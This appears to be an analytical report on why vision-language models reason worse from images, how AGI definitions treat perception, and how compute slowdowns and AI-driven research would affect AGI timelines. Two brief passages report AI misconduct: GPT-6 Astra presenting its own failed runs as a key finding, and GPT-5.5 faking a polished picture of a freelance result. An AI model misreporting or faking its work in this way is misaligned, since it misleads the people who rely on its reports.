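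Another test used analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". In a good set of vectors, Paris − France + UK should land near London. Text models put the right answer among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time, compared with less than 45% for image models.

Gideoni and colleagues combine these results with a theorem that an exact linear map from one set of vectors to another exists if and only if every linear relation in the first set also holds in the second. For example, if zebra = horse + stripes holds for the image vectors, it must also hold for the text vectors. They conclude that no linear map can align vision and language.

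Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Differences in similarity rule out only maps that preserve distances. The analogies hold in text but not in images, which by the theorem rules out an exact map from text to images. A vision-language model's projector maps images to text, and the missing analogies do not rule out a map in that direction.

In another experiment, they trained vision-language models after removing a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, from the paired images and text. The image model could already classify these objects and the language model could use the words, so only the link between them was missing. A version of LLaVA with 7 billion parameters named the missing objects in 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. For a much smaller captioning model, the rate fell from 84.0% to 1.2%. LLaVA described a pizza as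 a large, round pie with a crust and an umbrella as a colourful kite.

If images and words had matching arrangements, the projector could have placed "pizza" correctly using the concepts around it. A linear map between English and Spanish word vectors can do this for words left out of its training. LLaVA mostly could not, so a model of this design seems to need paired examples of nearly every concept it must name. Large developers have billions of captioned images, so the problem should mainly affect rare or new concepts.

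*Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, an ICLR 2026 paper, appears to be an earlier version of the same work. It describes the same kinds of experiment, and its title reappears as a section heading in the longer paper, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. The ICLR paper adds that reasoning and worked examples in the prompt do not fix existing failures. This is consistent with TokenSwap's results, in which reasoning models had a smaller gap but still had one.

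Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 versions of LLaVA that differed only in the image model. Versions whose image model was better aligned with the language model tended to do better on four tests of common visual failures, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. Alignment had almost no relationship with performance on two tests of visual and spatial reasoning. This pattern fits their explanation, but they have not shown that improving alignment reduces the failures. They also infer from the nature of the data that scale will not help, but they did not measure this. They found that larger image models captured somewhat more analogies, and they accept that partial convergence is likely.

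### Do models skip their working?

A second explanation is that models can read a question in an image but answer it without enough reasoning. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as typed text and as images of printed text. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% from text and 30.7% from images. Its average answer shrank from 617 characters to 32, which leaves little room for intermediate steps. Most of the models gave answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter when the question was an image.

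The mistakes fit this explanation. Among the 5,245 errors classified, calculation errors made up 16.7% of those made with images and 11.1% of those made with text. The shares of factual recall and logic errors were almost the same in both. When Qwen3-VL-8B was first asked to copy out the text of the image and then given that text as a new question, its GSM8K score returned to 94.8%.

Small changes in presentation can make models reason worse from images. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% on GSM8K when both the instruction and the question were in the image, but only 4.5% when the instruction was typed and the question was in the image. A model that could not read images would fail in both cases. Changing the font also changed accuracy by up to 38 points. Handwriting lowered it the most, even though the two models checked for reading errors misread only 0.9% to 6.1% of handwritten words. On questions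 about scientific articles, almost all the models did better with images of the original pages than with extracted text. The proposed explanation is that models have seen many such pages in training.

To improve reasoning from images, Sun and colleagues collected a model's own correct answers to typed questions, including the working, and trained it to give the same answers when it saw the questions as images. They adjusted only a small set of added parameters in the language model. Qwen3-VL-8B's image score on GSM8K rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, while its text score barely changed. After the same training on GSM8K, InternVL3-8B improved from 33.9% to 68.0% on MMLU images, which it had not trained on. When Qwen3-VL-8B trained on MMLU, however, the gap between its text and image scores closed mainly because its text score fell from 78.4% to 72.2%.

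When the whole question was an image, GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, lost less than 1.5 points on each of three printed tests and gained slightly on GSM8K. Skipping the working is therefore mostly a problem in smaller open models. It also cannot explain much of the TokenSwap gap. TokenSwap's standard prompt asked for a single letter, so ordinary models normally wrote no working for either version of a question.

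### Separating reading errors from reasoning errors

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, the paper that introduced a training method called TIGER, measured what remains when models do write out their working. Their prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in every case. They tested each model on 500 mathematics problems in three forms: the original text, an image of the text, and the model's own transcription of that image. This splits the gap into two parts:

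text − image = (text − transcription) + (transcription − image)

The first bracket is the loss from misreading, and the second is the loss that remains even though the model has shown it can extract the text.

| Model | Text | Own transcription | Image | Lost in reading (points) | Lost in reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% | −2.1 | 13.0 |
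| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% | −0.9 | 5.5 |

Misreading accounts for almost none of the gap in these models. Lau and colleagues also emphasise that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers followed a correct transcription, but that figure is less informative because the model fails about a quarter of the problems even as typed text, and many of those errors would occur in any format.

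Lau and colleagues report that differences in answer length do not explain the gap. If so, skipped working and poor use of the image are separate problems. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points on GSM8K in the study by Sun and colleagues, but only about 5 in Lau and colleagues' study, where the prompt asked for working. The comparison is rough because the mathematics problems were different, but it suggests that skipped working causes the largest losses and that a smaller loss remains when the model shows its working.

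Newer models still show this smaller loss, especially on hard questions. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, scored 82.0% from text and 77.8% from images. Two recent open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, lost 10.1 and 8.3 points. On the easier mathematics problems, all three lost between 2 and 3 points.

TIGER selects problems that a model solves as text but not as images, then applies reinforcement learning to the image versions. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the mathematics images from 70.9% to 82.4%. Training on the same problems as text raised it to 79.3%, so most of the gain came from extra training in mathematics. Across models and tests, training on images beat training on text by an average of 3.1 points.

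The method also helped with real pictures, although the training images contained only printed text. Qwen3-VL-8B improved by 11.3 points on a test of mathematical diagrams, but by only 0.9 on charts and 1.4 on spatial questions for robots. To find out where the change had occurred, the team inserted the trained model's internal representations of the images into the original model. This alone raised the original model's mathematics score from 70.9% to 75.2%, so training had made the image representations themselves easier to reason from.

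### Combining facts from different modalities

Real tasks often require a model to combine what it reads with what it sees or hears. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compose and Fuse* by giving logic puzzles to four open models of 5.6 to 8 billion parameters. A puzzle might state that anyone who is friendly, purple and red is also clean. The model had to find three facts about a person, each of which could be text, speech or a simple diagram.

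The models averaged 94.6% with all three facts in text, 82.4% with speech, and 73.2% with diagrams. With one fact in each form, accuracy fell to 52.0%, where guessing would give 25%. Combining the facts caused a loss beyond the difficulty of understanding diagrams, because the mixed puzzles had only one diagram and should otherwise have been easier than those with three. This loss varied a great deal among models. Phi-4 Multimodal scored 79.1% on the mixed puzzles and 80.0% with diagrams alone.

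Extra modalities helped when each was enough to solve the puzzle by itself, and accuracy then averaged 98.7%. But the models did not always rely on the modality they handled best. When text, speech and a diagram supported different answers, Baichuan-Omni gave the diagram's answer 49% of the time, although it did worst with diagrams in most of the other tests.

Wang and colleagues found two partial remedies. Three of the models could identify the individual facts almost perfectly, and they solved many more puzzles when the team split the task into two prompts, one for listing the facts and one for reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy also rose when the team made the model spread its attention more evenly in the first four layers of processing. The same change in later layers had little effect.

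The two-prompt remedy resembles the transcription that worked for Sun and colleagues and for Lau and colleagues. It suits these puzzles because a short sentence can describe everything that matters in each diagram. It would help less with a crowded street or an X-ray, where a written description would omit details the model later needs.

### Does visual information arrive too late?

A fourth explanation is that models recognize what a picture shows too late in the network to recall some facts about it. To answer "In which city is this building?" from a photograph, a model must identify the building and then recall where it is. Language models retrieve many facts about a name in their early layers. If the model identifies the building only in a later layer, the layers that would have retrieved the city have already run.

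In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) take this account of factual recall from earlier research and look for evidence that models process images late. They worked mainly with PaliGemma-3B, a small model with 18 layers. Its image representations changed little in the first ten layers, and it paid most attention to images in the layers near the end. The researchers then copied representations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured how much the model's predictions changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. Copying early image representations produced a change of 0.20, compared with 34.23 for early text representations.

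The paper concludes that the model processes text first and consults the image late. But the model may instead have already moved what it needed from the image tokens to the text tokens by layer 15, in which case overwriting the image tokens would make little difference. The comparison with text is also uneven, because the text tokens include the position from which the model predicts its next word.

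Another of their tests gives the theory little support. Switching off the 20 attention components that focused most on images lowered the share of good captions from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions about images stayed at 68%. Most of the study's tests used only 100 to 200 examples, and none retrained a model to use images earlier. The results also fit poorly with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that the important mixing of modalities happened in the first four layers of Qwen2.5-Omni. Different models may combine images and text at different depths, so late processing is not yet a good general explanation.

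### Is the gap structural or a result of training?

Gideoni and colleagues consider the mismatch permanent because images and words contain different information. Sun and colleagues describe the gap as a "fixable misalignment" between how models behave on images and what they can do. The two teams studied different material, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. An image of a printed question contains the same words as the typed version, so a model need not do worse on it, and a little training removes most of the loss. But a photograph contains much information that the matching word does not, so success with printed questions does not prove that training can close the gap for photographs.

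TokenSwap offers the best evidence on pictures of objects. Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on about 117,000 examples in which pictures replaced some of the words. The gap shrank from 23.2 points to 16.7, while training on the same examples as plain text widened it to 26.8. A smaller experiment with another model reduced the gap from 30.3 points to 23.0, almost entirely because the model got better at answering questions with pictures. This was very little training by a developer's standards, so the remaining gap does not mark a limit.

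The team's choice of questions also counts against a purely structural explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer every question from captions of the pictures, so missing information cannot be the main reason that other models failed. The data also cannot explain why Qwen3-VL-4B and its reasoning version had such different gaps, because both received the same pictures. Training therefore explains most of the loss on printed text and at least a substantial part of the loss on pictures.

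The structural explanation is strongest for concepts that a model has never seen paired with words, because none of the training remedies was tested on them. Researchers could settle the question by training a model on TokenSwap pictures of many concepts, keeping other concepts out of all its paired data, and testing it on the excluded concepts. If the model recognised them, it would have learned a general way of translating pictures into words. If it did not, developers would have to supply paired examples for each new concept, and the shortage of good captions would limit progress more than model design.

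## Does AGI need to see and hear as well as people do?

Weak perception delays AGI only if AGI needs good perception. Some researchers include sight and hearing in their definition of AGI, while others think even perfect senses would not be enough without a body that acts in the world. Many people who expect AGI soon think AI will automate AI research before it perceives well, and then fix its own remaining weaknesses.

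### Perception as part of the definition

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their test on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. The test covers ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a system must score 100 to count as AGI. The last column of the table shows the most a system could score if it handled text perfectly but could neither see nor hear.

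| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Text-only maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 10 |
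| Total | 27 | 57 | 72 |

Without vision and hearing, a system could score at most 80. It would lose another 8 points for working memory, because only 2 of those 10 points are for text. Its actual maximum would be below 72, since other abilities include tasks such as naming the objects in a slideshow, recalling a film and drawing circles with a mouse.

The model scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and newer models are much better at vision. In 2025, perception was the largest gap. Vision, hearing and the perceptual parts of working memory accounted for 16 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. Long-term memory storage, which the team calls perhaps the most significant bottleneck, accounted for 10.

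Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable, and the result depends heavily on which weights are used. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the underlying theory lists 16 broad abilities, and the test leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. If all 16 counted equally, a system that lacked those six as well as sight and hearing could score at most 50%. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), which compares programs with human cognition, gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability and divides the rest among four abilities, one of them visual. A perfect text-only system would therefore score 37.5%.

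*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the models with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores so that strength in one skill cannot make up for the absence of another. This lowers GPT-5's vision score from 40% to 1.1%, but the result depends mostly on how the formula treats zeros. GPT-5 scored zero on two of the four visual skills, and raising both to 1% would lift the vision score to about 17%.

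A better argument for requiring perception is that one missing ability can severely limit an otherwise strong system. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with 90 points but no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and that poor visual reasoning limits what agents can do in complex software. However, a person blind from birth would lose 10 points for vision and up to 4 for visual working memory, yet clearly has general intelligence, so sight is not essential to it. But blind people still hear, touch and move, so their example does not show that text alone is enough.

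### Does understanding require a body?

Spiegel's essay in The Gradient argues that better eyes and ears would not give a language model real understanding. Besides the objection to joining separate modules, the argument has three main premises:

1. Symbols cannot fully represent many physical problems. Two people can play the board game Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way.
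2. A model trained to predict the next token keeps only what helps it predict. If shortcuts are easier to learn than a model of the world, it will learn the shortcuts.
3. Scaling worked for text and images because large stocks of both already existed. No comparable stock of data exists for bodies acting in the world.

Spiegel concludes that developers should start with a system that learns by interacting with its surroundings and uses one perception system for all inputs and one action system for all outputs.

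The second premise is the most disputed. Researchers trained a transformer on lists of legal Othello moves and could then read the state of the board from its internal values, which suggests that it had learned a model of the game. Spiegel replies that no description determines the whole state of the world the way a list of moves determines the whole board. The Othello model had also learned rules that fail in some games, such as treating square B4 as empty if B4 did not appear before A4 in the list.

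These flaws show that the model's picture of the board was imperfect, but they do not show that prediction can produce only shortcuts. A better test is how models handle unfamiliar situations. GPT-6.2 Astra worked out most of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games by acting and observing the results. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test where models play the card-based video game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at base difficulty. It won 35% of runs at the hardest level of the sequel, which came out in 2026, while top human players win about 95%. Models can therefore learn a good deal by interacting with software. But people could play these games on paper, so the results do not refute the first premise.

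Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta, also thinks language models are the wrong route. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) argues that an intelligent agent needs a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions so that the agent can compare plans before acting. LeCun's design predicts an abstract summary of the next state instead of every pixel, because most details of a scene, such as the exact movement of leaves, are unpredictable and irrelevant. He has also calculated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as there is in the text used to train the largest language models.

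The comparison with a child exaggerates the difference in useful information, because successive moments of sight are nearly identical. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which follows LeCun's design, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up objects and put them down. This supports LeCun's approach, but it also weakens Spiegel's third premise, because the model needed little robot data once it had learned from video.

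The case for embodiment is strongest if AGI has to repair cars and prepare food. It is weaker for work on a computer, where a model can act, observe the results and learn from them without a body.

### Could AI automate research before it sees well?

AI research is largely reading, writing code and interpreting numbers, so an AI might automate much of it before it can see well, and then help improve its own perception. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without people, and treat it as separate from AGI because it could arrive before or after AGI.

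The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate the date from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The time remaining is:

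t = d × log₂[(U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift at the milestone, and d is the time it takes for uplift minus 1 to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, so the milestone would arrive about 21 months after August 2026.

The current uplift is hard to measure. An experiment by METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees estimated an average of 4 in a survey, but they may overestimate the benefit. With the other values unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 would put the milestone 33 months away, and an uplift of 4 would put it 13 months away.

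None of these inputs measures sight or hearing. The group uses a different milestone for AGI, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. After automating coding, AI would therefore still have to master other abilities, including perception, to reach AGI.

How much automated coding would speed up that work depends on how much of the work is coding. If a share p of a project is coding, and coding becomes 20 times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

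1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ 20)

With p at 90%, a two-year project to improve perception would take three and a half months. With p at 50%, it would still take more than a year, because people would design the experiments, collect the data and judge the results at the old speed. Some improvements mostly require software changes, such as training a model to zoom in on an image. Others require more and better captions, which are scarce.

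The forecasters hope that research skill will develop along with coding skill, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. Lifland and colleagues cite a private estimate that AI speeds up AI research labour as a whole by a factor of 1.7, less than Kokotajlo's estimate for coding. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early results from a new test of AI research that suggest the answer is no, though the subtitle of Epoch AI's newsletter version says AI "will claim otherwise".

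*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of this kind of overconfidence. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Better vision would not have prevented this mistake. An AI that often makes such mistakes could write code for perception research very quickly, but people would still need to decide which results to believe.

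### What paid work reveals

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete freelance projects as well as the professionals who originally did them. It covers 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes several that combine modalities:

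- changing the stone in a 3D model of an engagement ring and producing realistic pictures of it
- making a 60-second animated advertisement to match a recorded voiceover
- turning a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements into a floor plan and pictures of a new bathroom

Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would find each result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by July 2026. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

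Better software around the models accounted for part of the rise up to July. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and added a second agent to criticise drafts. Agents could spend up to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, while the average project was worth $600.

Poor perception has evidently not stopped rapid progress in visual work, and it may not be the main limit. GPT-6 Astra had a better vision score than Fable 5.2 on Humanity's First Exam but completed only about half as many freelance projects. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the projects also test planning, use of software and professional finish.

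The reported failures are also mixed. A commenter on the article by Hong and colleagues cites figures from the index's first round, in which 45.6% of failures were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Neither category separates poor sight from other causes. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the result. The Center for AI Safety says operating professional software is one of the agents' weakest skills. Agents still could not do some short tasks in July, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, though they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

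The same weakness affects AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. Such errors are a problem for the idea that AI could fix its own perception, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to tell good work from bad. A judge that overlooks a malformed 3D model would reward the agent that made it. Tasks with a single checkable answer, such as counting objects, don't have this problem.

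In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in five areas including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt without help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but a human employee who submitted the same work would have had to revise or redo every task. Fable 5.1 could make basic charts well enough for the staff to use, but when asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, it crammed in so much that the chart communicated little.

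*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including those two, met the standard for employees. Passing the Remote Labor Index would not show that a model meets that standard. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index's projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, unlike a whole job.

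### How the answer depends on the definition

On 6 September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" about GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, replied within hours that Huang had not defined AGI. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether the model's poor counting matters to the claim. The table lists what the main definitions would require.

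| Milestone | Good sight and hearing? | Physical skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (not AGI) | Not necessarily | No |
| Median human level on most cognitive tasks | Probably, though "most" allows some gaps | No |
| Human level on most economically valuable work | For many jobs | Only if physical jobs count |
| 100 points on the Hendrycks test | Yes | No |
| Top expert level on virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes, at expert level | No |
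| Spiegel's definition | Yes | Yes |

A lasting weakness in perception would delay AGI most under the last three definitions, because strengths in other areas could not make up for it. Under an economic definition, a model that counts badly could still do a large share of remote work, and each improvement in its vision would let it do more jobs. The definition based on most cognitive tasks would be affected least, since a system might meet it while failing some visual puzzles that children can solve.

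## How much would slower growth in computing power delay AGI?

To predict when AGI will arrive from growth in compute, a forecaster needs a milestone and an estimate of how ability depends on compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) define milestones using METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an agent completes half the time. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. They conclude that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon will too.

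A long time horizon is not the same as AGI. Lifland and colleagues point out that nobody knows what horizon corresponds even to their Automated Coder milestone, or whether any finite horizon does. The horizon is also becoming harder to measure for new models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. But few other measures of ability have a record long enough to compare with six years of growth in compute.

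### From compute to a time horizon

The model of Whitfill and colleagues makes three assumptions:

1. The time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, A × C. C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the compute, A triples.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments. A increases at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help.
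3. Training and experiments each take a fixed share of R&D compute, so both grow at the same rate as the total, g.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, then:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The second assumption gives the growth of A. Dividing the expression by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate is steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so A must grow at λ/β times the rate of E. If algorithms improve faster than that, new ideas become scarce and progress slows until the two rates match. Therefore:

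growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The factors multiplying g are constant, so halving g halves the growth rate of the horizon. These growth rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold a year is twofold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, the horizon grows 89% as fast as compute. Fourfold yearly growth in compute would double the horizon every 6.8 months, very close to the observed seven months.

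### What different slowdowns would do

Suppose agents now have a time horizon of eight hours, and it doubles every four months. Eight doublings would bring it to 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work. That would take 32 months at the current pace, until August 2029, or 64 months if the growth rate halved, until April 2032.

The table applies the same rule to other growth rates, assuming that R&D compute now grows fourfold a year. The leading developers' growth might slow to about 2.5-fold a year once their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. If spending stopped growing and only price-performance improved, the rate would eventually fall to 1.35-fold a year.

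| Yearly growth in R&D compute | Time per doubling | Time for eight doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4 months | 32 months |
| 2.5-fold | 6.1 months | 48 months |
| 2-fold | 8 months | 64 months |
| 1.35-fold | 18.5 months | 12.3 years |

These figures assume that the slowdown starts immediately. If growth halved only after two years, six of the eight doublings would already have happened. The last two would take 16 months instead of 8, so the delay would be 8 months instead of 32.

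### How well the rule fits real models

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes from two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods at every size, so differences in ability should come mainly from compute. The researchers inferred most time horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

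If γ is constant, the points should lie on parallel straight lines on a log-log plot. A single slope for all 30 points explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The lines flattened slightly for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which was too little for the largest. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9%.

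This is reasonable evidence for the first assumption across about four orders of magnitude of compute, although it comes from only two families of older models. It does not support the second assumption, because the comparison holds the algorithms fixed and so cannot show what makes them improve.

### The projected delays

For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending forecast from 2025, in which growth continues at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They compared the resulting dates with a simple continuation of the trend:

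| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if γ falls as compute grows | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. The last row uses a curve that fits the flattening in the test data slightly better than a straight line does. A small bend in that curve more than triples the delay, so the projections are very sensitive to how the largest models behave.

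The projections also depend on the old doubling time of seven months. If the horizon is now eight hours and doubles every four months, it will reach one working month in mid-2028. Most of that progress would come before OpenAI's projected slowdown, so the four-year delay would shrink to a few months. An earlier slowdown would cause a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and using the result.

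### Do better algorithms depend on compute?

The 50% figure depends on the assumption that developers find better algorithms only as fast as their compute for experiments allows. If algorithms improved at a fixed rate regardless of compute, a slowdown would affect only one of the two sources of growth. The next table shows how long the eight doublings would then take if growth in compute fell from fourfold to twofold a year.

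| Yearly gain from algorithms | Fall in the horizon's growth rate | Time for eight doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 33% | 48 months |
| 3.5-fold | 26% | 43 months |
| 37-fold | 14% | 37 months |
| Any, if algorithms depend on compute | 50% | 64 months |

The first three rates are the lower bound, central value and upper bound of an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues. They calculated it by dividing the growth rate of the time horizon by γ and then subtracting the growth rate of training compute. Their central value is close to the threefold figure that Genewein and colleagues used, but the 95% confidence interval is very wide.

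Other estimates are higher because they measure catch-up, the rate at which the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. One estimate for models released between 2023 and 2025 was 16-fold to 60-fold a year, but this range is uncertain because the results for individual levels of ability ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. Distillation from larger models can make catch-up faster than progress at the frontier, so catch-up is a better guide to how quickly competitors could copy the first AGI than to when that AGI will arrive.

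Developers' spending supports the idea that algorithmic progress depends on compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 90% of its R&D compute on work other than the final training runs of released models, which would make little sense if experiments contributed little to that progress.

Recent progress is harder to explain this way. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the horizon grew tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. Yet OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise only about 80% in 2025, which would buy roughly 2.4 times as much compute after allowing for cheaper chips. By the formula above, the horizon should have doubled about every 11 months. The post argues that companies can discover methods, such as reinforcement learning, that greatly improve models while using a small fraction of training compute. But such discoveries may be rare, and the post predicted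 a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

Researchers' labour could also partly replace compute. Whitfill and colleagues added staff to the model, with numbers growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the number of staff grows slowly.

In the same equation, effective research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. No company could hire that quickly, but AI could supply the extra labour if its contribution kept multiplying. The model therefore cannot describe an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and each improvement makes the next one faster. In a November 2025 article in Epoch AI's collection of forecasting work, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate over such an explosion rests on shakier data than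 most people realise, and call for experiments.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI can replace compute in research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

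This is hard to reconcile with a model in which compute alone drives progress. Under that model, Anthropic's R&D compute would have had to grow about sixteenfold a year, instead of about fourfold, to double the pace. R&D already used about 60% of the company's compute in 2025, so even if Anthropic had moved all its chips to R&D while its total compute grew fourfold, R&D compute would have grown less than sevenfold.

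The acceleration itself is uncertain, however. METR's main estimate, which uses an internal index of benchmark scores, is 1.9 times the earlier rate. Depending on the method, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would leave little acceleration to explain, to 2.9. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping if the doubling is real. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

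1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Algorithmic gains need both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing. Cotra's rough guess for the amount needed now is ten times.

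Anthropic's employees informally report a similar figure of about twelve times. The calculation also shows that a shortage of compute would limit automated research so strongly that a tenfold increase in labour would only double overall progress.

The second step assumes that compute for experiments did not increase to match. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did, because a company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses this relation:

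software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

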